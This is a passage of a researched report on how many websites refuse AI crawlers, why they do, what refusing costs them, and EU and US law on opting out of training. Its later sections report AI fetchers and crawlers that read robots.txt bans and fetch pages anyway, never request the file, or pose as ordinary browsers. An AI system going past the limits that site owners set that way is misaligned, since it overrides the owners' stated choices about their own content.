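| Encyclopedia | Yes | No | 40 |
| Video site | Yes | No | 5 |
| Travel-booking site | Yes | No | 5 |
| Local newspaper | No | Yes | 10 |
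| Cycling forum | No | No | 10 |
| Recipe blog | No | No | 8 |
| Bicycle shop | No | No | 3 |
| Village choir | No | No | 3 |
| Plumber | No | No | 1 |

The share of the web that refuses AI crawlers depends on which sites are counted and whether the share is measured in sites or text. In a hypothetical web of ten sites where only one, a newspaper, refuses, the share of all sites is 10%. If the newspaper is one of four popular sites, the share of popular sites is 25%. If it is one of two news sites, the share of news sites is 50%. If it has 15 million of the 100 million tokens on all ten sites, the share of text is 15%.

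If ninety small businesses join this web, each with a page or two of text, the share of sites that refuse falls to 1%, even though nobody has changed a rule. The rates for popular sites and for news sites stay at 25% and 50%, and the share of tokens hardly changes. National domain lists contain many sites like the plumber's, which is why Lawenda's 1.3%, the 10.6% for the million most visited sites and IPTC's 41.3% can all be right. Lawenda's data show the same effect among German sites. Only 0.70% of them refuse, but the rate is 31.3% among the 131 that rank in the world's top 10,000.

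The result also depends on which crawlers are counted. Suppose the cycling forum now bans GPTBot and no other crawler. Longpre and colleagues count a site's text as restricted if the site bans even one crawler, so restricted tokens rise from 15% to 25%. That is correct for OpenAI, but Anthropic has still lost only 15% of the text. Rules aimed at one company are common. In Lawenda's study, between 20% and 42% of the sites that refuse crawlers by name, depending on the country, name only one operator's crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that some newspapers, including *The Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, admit OpenAI's crawlers under a licence and ban the others. A count of GPTBot bans would wrongly record those newspapers as open.

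The percentages also depend on which sites a study counts. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), a study of sites that stayed popular from 2022 to 2024, leaves out those with no robots.txt file. Only 55.6% of the million most visited sites have the file, so leaving out the rest would raise the share that ban GPTBot from 10.6% to about 19%. IPTC keeps publishers that turned away its own crawler, since it can still read their robots.txt files. It writes that leaving them out would raise every percentage, but it should lower them, because these publishers are the most likely to refuse AI crawlers. IPTC is still right to keep them.

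### The claim that four in ten popular sites are closed

A much less reliable figure of 40% for popular sites in general has also circulated in 2026. It comes from Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools and so has a commercial interest in how hard the web is to scrape. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 11,100 popular landing pages and reports that 12.7% ban an AI crawler by name and a further 27.2% block every crawler through a wildcard rule. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* adds the two to reach 39.9%.

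The second number, 27.2%, conflicts with another article from the same company about the same data. Andrews's *75% of the web uses robots.txt* reports that only 1.4% of the sites have a blanket ban on all paths. The figures may differ because the 27.2% includes wildcard rules that close only part of a site, such as its checkout pages. Nearly every shop has such rules, and crawlers can still read the rest of the site. Replacing 27.2% with 1.4% would bring the total to about 14%, close to the 13.4% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found for GPTBot in the top 100,000.

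Thunderbit (2026), another vendor, reports that 20.3% of the sites it could read in the world's top 10,000 block at least one AI crawler. That is about half of Zyte's 40% headline figure, although sites on Thunderbit's list should, if anything, refuse more often. It falls between the academic figures for the top thousand and the top 100,000. The 40% figure is therefore not a good estimate for popular sites as a whole. Zyte's count of sites that name an AI crawler looks sound enough to follow up, as does its finding that 64% of newspapers name one, although IPTC's broader group of news publishers has a lower rate.

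### Refusals that owners did not write

Many site owners have never edited a robots.txt file, because the company that hosts their site or runs their online shop generates it for them. Lawenda therefore compared each refusal with the templates that such companies use, and grouped files that were identical byte for byte.

On the Czech list, 78% of refusals came from vendor defaults, meaning settings that refuse AI training unless the owner changes them. The share was 71% on the Slovak list and between 15% and 20% on the other three. Most of the Czech and Slovak cases trace back to Shoptet, a company that runs online shops. Its template adds the line that permits search and refuses training, and 60.3% of its Czech shops carry it. Archived files from a sample of 25 shops show that the line appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. A trial shop opened in November came with the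 refusal already selected. Some Shoptet sellers may therefore have opted out of AI training without knowing it.

Without those shops' refusals, the Czech rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%, and the Slovak rate 0.88% instead of 2.94%. Both would have been close to Germany's. Lawenda estimates that shop platforms account for 84–90% of the difference between these two countries and Germany. The estimate is a statistical association and can't separate the platforms' effect from other differences between countries, but the timing of Shoptet's change makes the explanation convincing.

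Few site owners change their platform's default setting for AI crawlers, whether or not the default is to block them. IdoSell, a Polish shop platform, blocks AI crawlers unless the merchant allows them, and 95.2% of its 2,558 Polish shops block them. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt file has to be switched on, and at most 2.1% of the sites Cloudflare serves in any of the five countries use it. Squarespace, a website builder, offers a similar switch, and 0.19% of its live sites have used it.

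Because of this delegated consent, as Lawenda calls it, the number of sites that refuse AI crawlers doesn't show how many owners object to AI training. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences between otherwise identical files, only 0.23–0.44% of sites had refusals that looked individually written. The absence of a refusal is equally hard to interpret, because sites on a platform that doesn't add one stay open to AI crawlers without their owners having decided anything. The law is unsettled on whether a default can count as the rights holder's own decision.

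The effect on developers can be large in smaller languages. One company's product decision changed the stated preference of thousands of Czech and Slovak shops about AI crawlers within weeks, and a later release could change it back. Annual surveys would miss such a reversal, and a survey in July 2026 would have found a much lower refusal rate in the Czech Republic than one in October.

### Sites that Common Crawl cannot see

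Lawenda's domain lists come from Common Crawl, so they rarely include sites that have banned CCBot. Many studies of this kind share this weakness. In the invented web of ten sites, the newspaper bans CCBot, so a researcher who started from Common Crawl's list would find nine sites, none of which refuses, and report a refusal rate of 0%.

Slovakia's domain registry publishes all its registered names, so Lawenda could measure the bias there. Of 10,000 Slovak domains sampled at random, 7,787 answered, and 4.30% of those refused AI training, compared with 2.94% on the list from Common Crawl. The list therefore understated the refusal rate by about a third. The difference came from sites that ban CCBot, which made up 2.75% of the sampled sites off the list and 0.35% of those on it. Other refusals were about equally common in both groups.

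The list also overstated the role of vendor defaults, which accounted for 71% of Slovak refusals in the list but only 30% in the random sample. Individual files accounted for 22% in the list and 47% in the sample. Cloudflare's managed file bans CCBot, so 46 of the 47 sampled sites that use the file were missing from the list. The high shares for vendor defaults in the Czech Republic and Slovakia are therefore probably overstated, and the refusal rates in all five countries are probably too low. Only the Slovak registry publishes its full list of domains, so the size of the error in the other countries is unknown.

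The 2024 audit has a milder form of the same problem. Its three corpora also come from Common Crawl, but they end before most sites began to ban CCBot. The same method applied to a 2026 corpus would miss many more of the refusing sites, and finding them would require an independent list of domains.

### Refusals outside robots.txt

Most of these studies read robots.txt because most refusals are there. Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, in *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, examined about 4 million domains and found that robots.txt remains the dominant way to state permissions. Dedicated files such as ai.txt were only beginning to appear, mainly on technology sites. In each of Lawenda's five countries, crawler rules and Content Signals make up more than 93% of refusals. TDMRep, the protocol designed for European copyright law, is the main signal for at most 1.73% of refusals. At the beginning of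 2024, *A Survey of Web Content Control for Generative AI* (2024) found its file on 45 hosts.

Longpre and colleagues found that by April 2024, 45–55% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites whose terms of service restrict the use of their data, about eight times the share under a robots.txt ban. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of about 23% to 83% for RefinedWeb. Many of the clauses are general bans on automated collection, and terms that specifically address generative AI became common only in 2024. Lawenda looked for clauses that refuse text and data mining or AI training, and estimated that fewer than 0.1% of sites in each of the five countries have them. The 45–55% figure is therefore an estimate of how much text a developer would lose if it had to honour every clause against scraping, and a poor guide to how many site owners have thought about AI. Longpre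 and colleagues note that most crawlers don't heed these terms in practice.

Researchers have found a similar pattern in data used to train image models. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) studied CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned image links extracted from Common Crawl. It examined the 50 domains that host the most images in an English-language subset. Those domains host about 45% of the subset's images, and 60% of that share comes from domains whose terms prohibit scraping. So a little over a quarter of the subset is confirmed to come from domains that prohibit scraping. Hardly any of the terms mention AI.

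An image's address also often points to a delivery network or a storage service such as Amazon's, whose terms may not reflect the wishes of the site that displays the image. Nobody can find the relevant terms for these images from the dataset alone, because it doesn't record the page where each image appeared.

In Lee and colleagues' robots.txt results, about 48% of the images from hosts with a readable robots.txt file come from hosts that ban GPTBot from the whole site. This is high for a public dataset, partly because a few large hosts supply so many of the images. The share rises to 93.1% when only hosts whose files mention GPTBot are counted, so that figure overstates how common refusal is.

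All these surveys miss network-level blocking, so a publisher that blocks GPTBot only at the network level counts as open. *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reuters and *Time* now block AI bots by default and admit only approved crawlers. A publisher can do this partly in robots.txt by banning all crawlers and listing exceptions, but Lawenda's main count would ignore that ban because the ban doesn't name AI crawlers.

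## Why do sites refuse, and what does refusing cost them?

Site owners who refuse AI crawlers complain of lost visitors, overloaded servers, and use of their work without payment or consent. The evidence is strongest for lost visitors, though banning training crawlers, the usual form of refusal, does little to bring visitors back. How much a site loses by refusing depends mostly on whether refusing also removes it from search results. For most sites, that depends on Google. Since 3 December 2026, a UK rule has limited Google's power to penalise sites that refuse.

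### Fewer visitors from search

Cloudflare measures what sites get back for being crawled by counting how many pages a company's crawlers request for each visitor the company refers. *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026) compiles Cloudflare's figures. Google's crawlers request about five pages per visitor. Anthropic's requested 286,000 in January 2025, 38,000 in July 2025 and fewer than 2,000 in July 2026. OpenAI's ratio was in the high hundreds in mid-2026.

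These ratios exaggerate the imbalance somewhat. Visits from a chatbot's phone app often carry no label showing where they came from, so Cloudflare misses some of them. Training crawlers also send no visitors by design, so a company that trains heavily will have a high ratio even if its search product refers many readers. Even so, an owner who compares five pages crawled per visitor with several hundred has a fair complaint.

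Google's AI summaries probably reduce visits to sites more than chatbots do. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 US adults, including 68,879 Google searches. Chowdhury reports that people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. Pew does not claim that the summaries caused the difference, and they may appear more often for simple questions that people would have settled without clicking.

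Publishers' own figures also show falling traffic. Helen Havlak, publisher of the technology site The Verge, said in Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) that much of the decline in its Google traffic coincided with the rise of AI Overviews. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, estimated that visits to 30 large news sites fell by about 13% after August 2024, relative to the 100 largest retail sites. Google had introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, which fits the timing but doesn't rule out other causes.

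Refusing GPTBot or Google-Extended does not keep a site's pages out of AI Overviews, because Googlebot collects the pages they use. Owners who banned training crawlers because of falling search traffic were mostly refusing the wrong program.

### Server load

Serving crawlers also costs sites money. Chowdhury reports that 57.5% of web page requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026 were automated. That figure includes search engines, price checkers and many other programs, so it doesn't show how much of the load AI companies cause.

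A crawler's request can put more load on a site's server than a person's. Content delivery networks keep copies of popular pages, so if a hundred cyclists read the same hub-gear thread, the forum's server may have to build the page only once. A crawler working through the archive requests thousands of old threads that nobody else is reading, and the server has to build each one. The marketing publication PPC Land mentions joint research by Cloudflare and the university ETH Zurich on this problem. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* cites anecdotal reports of AI crawlers putting as much load on small sites as a deliberate attack would. Most of the evidence about small sites is anecdotal, but load is probably the easiest motive for anyone who runs a server to understand.

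### Payment and consent

Refusing AI crawlers can help a site sell access to its pages, since a developer has little reason to pay for pages it can collect free. When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) consulted on Google's use of publishers' pages, the Financial Times, the News Media Association and Cloudflare all said finer controls would help publishers negotiate terms, according to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026). Some popular sites have lifted their bans on AI crawlers, and *Somesite I Used To Crawl* suggests licensing deals as a likely reason.

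Other objections don't depend on losing money. Some respondents told the CMA that publishers had agreed to let Google crawl their pages so it could display and link to them in search results, and that generative AI goes beyond that agreement. Several wanted Google to ask permission first.

Visual artists make a similar objection, and many also see AI training as a threat to their living. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After an explanation, many said they would like to use it against AI crawlers, but most did not trust AI companies to obey it. The study also examined more than 1,100 artists' websites to see how much control their hosting services allowed, and concluded that artists often lack both the knowledge and the technical means to refuse.

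The survey covers artists, who have unusually strong reasons to object, so its results don't carry over to businesses such as plumbers or bicycle shops. It does show that an artist's open robots.txt file is poor evidence of consent, so studies that count refusals will miss many objectors.

### The mixed-use problem

OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, so a newspaper can refuse training and stay in OpenAI's search results. Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI, so Google decides which uses a site owner can refuse separately, and therefore what the owner loses by refusing.

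That gives Google a great deal of power over sites. Its search engine supplies about 88% of referral traffic, according to Chowdhury, so few publishers can do without it. Klaudia Jaźwińska, who studies AI and journalism at Columbia University, told Michigan Public in July 2025 that publishers were in a bind because opting out of AI Overviews meant opting out of Google. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that far fewer popular sites ban Googlebot than GPTBot, which fits her description.

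Google has since reduced what sites lose by refusing its AI search features. On 3 June 2026 it began testing a setting in Search Console, its dashboard for site owners, that removes a site from AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features. The setting reached sites worldwide on 31 August, according to *Google's AI opt-out control is now live on every site*, a report by the marketing agency Relevant Audience. Site owners now have three main ways to refuse Google.

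| What the owner refuses | How | What the owner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Training of Gemini models | Google-Extended | Links from Gemini's answers |
| AI features in Google Search | The Search Console setting | Links from those features |
| All of it | A ban on Googlebot | Google Search |

The Search Console setting applies to the whole site and includes it by default, according to PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews*. Google says it won't use the setting to rank sites in ordinary results.

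Site owners still have trouble estimating how much traffic they would lose by using the setting. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports of how often a site appears in AI features. Relevant Audience noted that the reports still didn't include clicks when the setting reached every site. The cycling forum's owner could learn how often an AI summary had displayed the hub-gear thread, but not how many cyclists had followed the link.

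### The UK's requirement on Google

The CMA imposed its conduct requirement on the same day that Google began its test. It could do this because in October 2025 it had given Google "strategic market status" in general search, which allows it to set rules for Google's conduct there. Under the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, most of the obligations took effect on 3 December 2026.

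Google must now let publishers stop it from using pages collected for search to train or ground its AI, both in search features and in other services such as Gemini. It must not rank a site lower in its ordinary results for refusing, or get around the refusal by acquiring the pages elsewhere. It must also credit sources clearly and give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their pages in AI search features. A "publisher" is anyone who puts content on the web, so a cycling forum has the same rights as the BBC. From 3 March 2027, Google must also let publishers keep individual pages out of grounding in search.

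The rules cover only what Google's AI services show to people in the UK, although Google may apply them more widely. They do not require Google to remove text that its models have already learned from. Google may still use open-source datasets containing pages whose owners have refused. Publishers objected that this would let Google ignore their choice, but the CMA answered that such datasets are open to everyone.

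The CMA did not make Google separate training from grounding outside search, so Google-Extended still covers both. Google had argued that separate controls would allow "free-riding", with publishers getting visits from AI answers while withholding the text that makes those answers possible. The argument has some merit, but a site that allows grounding already supplies text for the answer, and Microsoft lets sites make the two choices separately. The CMA gave a narrower reason, which was that its concern was Google's power in search and it had seen no evidence that a further split was necessary to address it.

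Some publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI, which would make it easier for outsiders to see whether it was complying. The CMA decided that a second crawl of the whole web would cost Google and site owners more than better controls would. Cloudflare has tried to get some of the same transparency through commercial pressure. In August 2026 it announced that operators of mixed-use crawlers would have to show publicly that refusing training doesn't harm a site's search results, or lose access to Cloudflare sites that disallow training.

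It is too early to tell whether the UK requirement works. Some respondents doubted that publishers could afford to leave AI Overviews even with a promise of fair ranking, because the summaries are so prominent on the results page. The CMA acknowledged these concerns and said it would bring forward further measures on fair payment if needed. It expects the new controls to strengthen publishers' bargaining position, but it expects publishers' withdrawals to have little effect on the quality of Google's models, partly because Google already has a large index. If it is right about model quality, publishers will have less bargaining power than it expects.

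### Did blocking cost news publishers readers?

The most quoted estimate of what sites lose by refusing AI crawlers concerns OpenAI's, which have no role in Google Search. Zhao (Rutgers Business School) and Berman (the Wharton School) studied the same 30 large news sites, including CNN, *The New York Times* and the BBC. They used archived robots.txt files to find when each site first banned an OpenAI crawler. Twenty-four did, starting in mid-2023.

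They then compared traffic at sites that had started blocking with traffic at sites that started later. Suppose one newspaper blocks in August and another in November. If the first loses 10% of its visits between July and September while the second loses 3%, they would attribute the seven-point difference to the block. That is correct only if, without the block, traffic at both newspapers would have changed by the same percentage.

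The first version of the paper, in December 2025, put the loss at 23% of monthly visits. To check that the missing visitors weren't just bots, the paper repeated the analysis with Comscore's desktop browsing data from a panel of US households and found a loss of 14%. A revised version in April 2026 lowered the main estimate to about 7% of weekly visits within six weeks. The household estimate in that version is imprecise, and the effect is no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks. Smaller sites show no effect. The 7% estimate supersedes the 23% figure, which PPC Land still quoted alongside it in August 2026.

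Zhao and Berman took reasonable precautions. In the first version of their paper, sites that blocked AI crawlers and sites that had not yet done so had similar traffic trends beforehand. In the revision, they also checked what else the publishers changed in robots.txt at the same time and found no new rules for search crawlers. But a robots.txt file doesn't show whether a publisher tightened its paywall, redesigned its site or began blocking bots at the network level that month. Publishers also chose when to block, and those that blocked first may have differed in ways that affected their traffic later.

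It is also hard to see how the block could have had an effect so quickly. A ban on GPTBot keeps pages out of future models, which would take far longer than six weeks to reach the public. The paper suggests that publishers who block appear less often in AI answers and so lose readers' attention. Blocking the crawler that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users could have that effect at once, but the paper acknowledges that its data come from before AI search was widely used.

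The first version's result for mid-sized publishers, ranked roughly 34th to 164th in the household panel, gives further reason for doubt. The same method implies that blocking raised their visits by about 60%, and nobody has proposed a convincing reason why banning OpenAI's crawlers would attract that many readers. The method was probably picking up other differences between publishers, and it may have done so for the large ones too. The study is decent evidence that large news sites lost some visits around the time they blocked, but it is weak evidence that the block was the cause and offers almost no guidance for a cycling forum.

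### One owner's choice

The forum's owner can ban GPTBot without disappearing from any search engine. If the forum holds 10 million tokens, as in the invented web of ten sites, it would make up less than a millionth of FineWeb's 15 trillion. Admitting GPTBot brings the owner no payment and makes no noticeable difference to the next model, which the forum's members can use either way. The owner also loses almost nothing by refusing, but achieves little, because a chatbot can learn about hub gears from other sites. With so little at stake, a mild objection, a slow server or a hosting company's default is enough to decide whether the owner refuses.

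A forum that refuses Googlebot could lose most of its new readers, so that choice differs from refusing an AI crawler. A large newspaper's choice differs too, because it may be able to sell a licence to its articles.

Many small refusals add up. If 100,000 forums of the same size banned GPTBot, OpenAI would lose access to a trillion tokens, equal to a fifteenth of FineWeb. None of the owners would notice, but the loss would affect OpenAI and the people who use its models. If the owners also banned CCBot, researchers who rely on Common Crawl would lose the text too. An owner who cared about those researchers could allow CCBot, but one forum's text would matter as little to them as it does to OpenAI.

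## Does a refusal keep a page out of training data?

A refusal mainly affects future crawls. When researchers tested the largest AI companies' training crawlers, nearly all obeyed robots.txt, so new pages on a refusing site mostly stay out of those companies' own crawls. Copies made before the refusal stay in circulation, and developers can still get the text from other sources. A refusal has legal force in the European Union if the owner states it in the right form, but it has little in the United States.

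### Which training crawlers obey

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* contains the most direct test. In September 2024, its researchers set up two small websites. One site's robots.txt file banned all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's banned AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages and logged every request for six months.

Of the nine AI crawlers that visited, seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, OpenAI's search crawler, ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, and the crawlers of Meta, Amazon and Apple. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file but fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. That visit was odd because ChatGPT-User should fetch a page only when a user asks for it, and the researchers had not asked.

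The test covers only crawlers that identified themselves accurately, so it would miss a company whose crawlers posed as ordinary browsers. The two test sites were also obscure and held little that a developer would break a rule to get.

*Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a less reassuring result from an earlier study by Kim and others, which found that scrapers obey some robots.txt rules and not others. Across three versions of the file, scrapers obeyed less as the rules became stricter. Bots from search-marketing tools obeyed most, search engines' crawlers were among the least obedient, and AI bots fell in between. Some of the disobedience came from impostors using the names of well-behaved crawlers, which may be why the two studies seem to disagree. Still, the rule most owners use against AI training is a ban on the whole site, which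 is about as strict as a rule can be.

Google-Extended has no crawler of its own, so nobody outside Google can run such a test on it, and a site owner has to take the company's word that it honors a refusal.

### Pages fetched for a chatbot's user

OpenAI warns that robots.txt may not apply to pages its chatbot fetches for a user. Perplexity, an AI search company, says its fetcher generally ignores the file, and Meta says its own may bypass it, while Anthropic makes no such exception.

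*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) compared some of these statements with practice between September and November 2026. The researchers hid a unique code in each test page on two of their own sites, asked the companies' models about the pages, and matched the answers to requests in the server logs. Anthropic's Claude-User had read robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User never requested the file. As far as the researchers could tell, neither did the fetcher from Elon Musk's xAI, which identified itself as an ordinary browser.

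The test sites allowed every crawler, so no fetcher broke a rule in this study. A company could also check the rules in a copy of robots.txt that another of its crawlers had collected. But OpenAI's documentation supports the same conclusion as the logs, and I see little reason to doubt that OpenAI treats robots.txt as optional here.

OpenAI's practice seems to have changed. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* reports that when ChatGPT and Meta's assistant were asked to visit its two test sites in November 2024, both read robots.txt and went no further. But of the 23 crawlers behind add-ons from ChatGPT's app store, all run by other companies, only one obeyed the file and 20 never requested it.

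TollBit, which sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that robots.txt disallowed, according to PPC Land. TollBit profits when publishers worry about this, so the figure calls for some caution. Search Engine World gave twelve assistants private web addresses, read the server logs, and concluded that the usual advice, that big providers honour robots.txt, is mostly wrong.

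Network-level blocking stops these visits more reliably, though some fetchers send more requests than others. When Chen and colleagues' server refused a page with a 403 code or reported it missing, the OpenAI and Anthropic fetchers sent one request and stopped. The xAI fetcher sent between 4 and 14 requests for a single question.

AI companies can fetch a page to answer a question without training on it. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse a page fetched for one user to answer others, sometimes for a day or more after the page has changed, but they did not test whether such copies later reach a training set. Owners who object only to training may have lost nothing, but some AI companies ignore the refusals of owners who object to any use of their text.

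### Copies that a refusal does not reach

Suppose the cycling forum opened in 2010 and its owner bans GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot in January 2026. From then on, CCBot adds none of the forum's threads to Common Crawl's archive. But the threads it captured in earlier years stay in the older releases, which developers have already downloaded and turned into training datasets such as FineWeb.

Developers can apply a new refusal to old copies of a site's pages, as Fan and colleagues and the Apertus team did. This requires a list of the domains that refuse, and it means losing their text. A developer who downloads the standard release and skips this step trains on the pages even if their owners have since refused.

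Reposts are harder to trace. If fifty newspapers print the same agency report, the text stays available until all fifty refuse AI crawlers, and a developer who removes duplicates needs only one copy.

Search engines also pass text on to other companies, as an experiment by Seiden and colleagues showed. They built 20 websites about invented people and gave each crawler its own version of the facts. One crawler might read that Alice comes from New York, and another that she comes from Los Angeles. If a chatbot later said Alice came from Los Angeles, the team knew which crawler had supplied the page.

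Of the 22 chatbots tested, 18 gave usable answers, and ten of those returned facts that only the crawlers of Google, Bing or the search engine Brave had seen. Some of these arrangements are public, such as Claude's use of Brave. But Perplexity and the Chinese chatbot Qwen returned facts that only Google's crawler had seen, and neither has a publicly documented link to Google. A site that bans every AI crawler by name but admits Googlebot can therefore still supply content to other companies' chatbots.

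The team then banned all crawlers in robots.txt on some sites and took others offline. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning the sites' content in both cases. Only Duck.ai, DuckDuckGo's assistant, stopped in both. Search engines and chatbots had collected the pages before the ban, so this does not show that twelve companies disobeyed it. The team did not test sites that refused crawlers from their first day, where fewer chatbots would probably have returned the content.

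In March 2026 the marketing-software company BuzzStream examined four million citations in AI answers and found only a weak link between blocking crawlers and being cited less. One of its explanations, according to PPC Land, is that some systems take titles and snippets from search results without ever requesting the page.

All these tests check whether text appears in a model's answers, which researchers can observe within days. Testing whether it was used in training would take much longer, since researchers would have to plant facts and wait for the next model. Seiden and colleagues suggest that their method would work for this too.

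### What the companies have promised to avoid

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to respect refusals addressed to their training crawlers. The promise doesn't cover archives or purchased collections, and neither does the shared token of October 2026.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. Its signatories commit to follow robots.txt both when they crawl and when others crawl on their behalf, so a signatory should not hire a scraping firm to collect what its own crawler may not. The commitment covers crawling, so it gives sites much less protection against a firm that collected their pages earlier and now sells them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, which does not cover copyright.

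A UK rule also bars Google, but no other company, from evading a refusal by getting the pages elsewhere. The rule exempts open datasets, though, and Common Crawl's archive is open to everyone.

### When a refusal binds in the EU

Collecting pages for training means copying them, which copyright normally lets the rights holder forbid. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, and TDMRep lets owners opt out of it. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for content online. If a refusal is valid, copying the page therefore requires permission. Research organisations have a separate exception in Article 3, which neither a reservation nor a contract can remove.

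Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations, whether or not anyone sues. According to one of the Act's recitals, this applies wherever the training took place. A regulator can ask OpenAI how it handles refusals, even though the cycling forum's owner could never afford to take the company to court.

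Until recently it was unclear whether the mining exception covers training generative models. The question reached the EU's Court of Justice when a Hungarian publisher, Like Company, sued Google over the use of its articles in Gemini. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports the opinion that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave on 3 November 2026. He considered training usually lawful under Article 4 if the developer had lawful access and avoided plainly illegal sources such as pirate libraries. He saw tighter limits where a chatbot fetches press articles live and retells them. The court often follows such opinions but is not bound by them, and it has not yet ruled.

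Szpunar also thought the court should not answer the questions on training, partly because nothing showed that Like Company's articles had been in Gemini's training data. Most owners would have the same problem. Even if a refusal is valid, a rights holder who cannot show that a company used the page has a weak case.

### What counts as machine-readable

In the leading case on what form a refusal must take, the stock photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had built an open dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. LAION had processed one of his pictures from an image agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited automated use, but they were written in ordinary English.

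He lost in Hamburg's regional court in 2024, where the judges relied on the research exception but remarked that a plain-language notice might count as machine-readable. He lost again in the higher regional court on 10 December 2025. According to Lawenda's summary, the judges there said it was disputed whether plain language counts, and that the requirement was open to any technology. They listed robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion.

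The timing mattered to the outcome because LAION copied the picture in 2021, and Kneschke had not shown that software of that year could have acted on a sentence in a website's terms. By the same reasoning, an identical sentence could be a valid refusal in 2026, because language models can now read it. That would help the many sites that refuse only in their terms of service, but no court has gone that far yet.

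The judges also accepted the agency's reservation as the photographer's own, because the agency held a licence from him. This helps owners who publish through an agency, but it does not settle whether a platform's default refusal also counts.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026, which dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) had previewed. It will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Lee and colleagues state without qualification that robots.txt is "legally enforceable" in Germany. This is probably right for a clear ban on AI crawlers, but the higher regional court was more careful.

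Other European courts have considered robots.txt directly, in cases unrelated to training. The Budapest Court of Appeal accepted it as a machine-readable objection in a dispute over a search engine's indexing. The District Court of Amsterdam, in a case about a news-monitoring service, found that a file excluding only certain AI crawlers was not a sufficient objection. If other judges follow Amsterdam, a forum that bans only GPTBot may not have reserved its rights against anyone else.

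National law varies too. Lawenda compares five countries that implemented the same article.

| Country | Condition for a refusal of mining online |
|---|---|
| Germany | Valid only in machine-readable form |
| Poland | Machine-readable format, with metadata |
| Czech Republic | Express, in an appropriate manner, by machine-readable means |
| Hungary | Objection in advance, in machine-readable form |
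| Slovakia | Express, with no required form |

A robots.txt line that a German judge accepts as a refusal might be rejected in Poland because it lacks metadata. The European Commission consulted on a list of accepted protocols between December 2025 and January 2026 but had not published one by October.

The directive also does not address refusals made after a page has been copied. Article 4 lets a miner keep lawful copies for as long as the mining requires. A developer that copied the cycling forum in 2022, when its file contained no refusal, can argue that the copy is still lawful. The forum's owner can answer that training a new model in 2027 involves new copies, which the refusal covers. As far as I can tell, no court has decided the question.

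### Fair use in the United States

No American statute gives site owners a right to opt out of AI training. If an owner sues for copyright infringement, the defendant can claim fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. Copying for a new purpose, which judges call transformative, is more likely to qualify as fair use.

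Three federal judges applied this test to AI training in 2025, and they did not agree.

In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross Intelligence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross had used summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool. The tool did not generate text, which limits what we can infer from the case about chatbots. Ross appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit.

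*Bartz v. Anthropic* went mostly the other way in June. Judge William Alsup ruled that training a language model on books was highly transformative and a fair use, including when Anthropic had bought and scanned the books. He did not extend that ruling to the pirated copies that the company had kept in a permanent library. Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning on training.

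Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favor, with evident reluctance. He thought training without permission would often be unlawful because a model could flood the market with works that compete with the books it was trained on. But the thirteen authors who sued lost because they had not brought evidence of such harm. He did not yet rule on a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them.

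For a site that refuses crawlers in order to sell licences, the important disagreement is whether lost fees count as market harm. Alsup and Chhabria both held that an author can't count the fee an AI company would have paid for training, since that would assume the author was entitled to it. Bibas did count the potential market for AI training data. A refusal with a price attached therefore strengthens the owner's case on market harm under his view but not under theirs.

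None of the three cases depended on whether a site had refused crawlers, because the works were books and legal summaries, not web pages. *Bartz* suggests that how a developer obtained a copy can matter, but a pirated book is very different from a public page that the server sent to anyone who requested it.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

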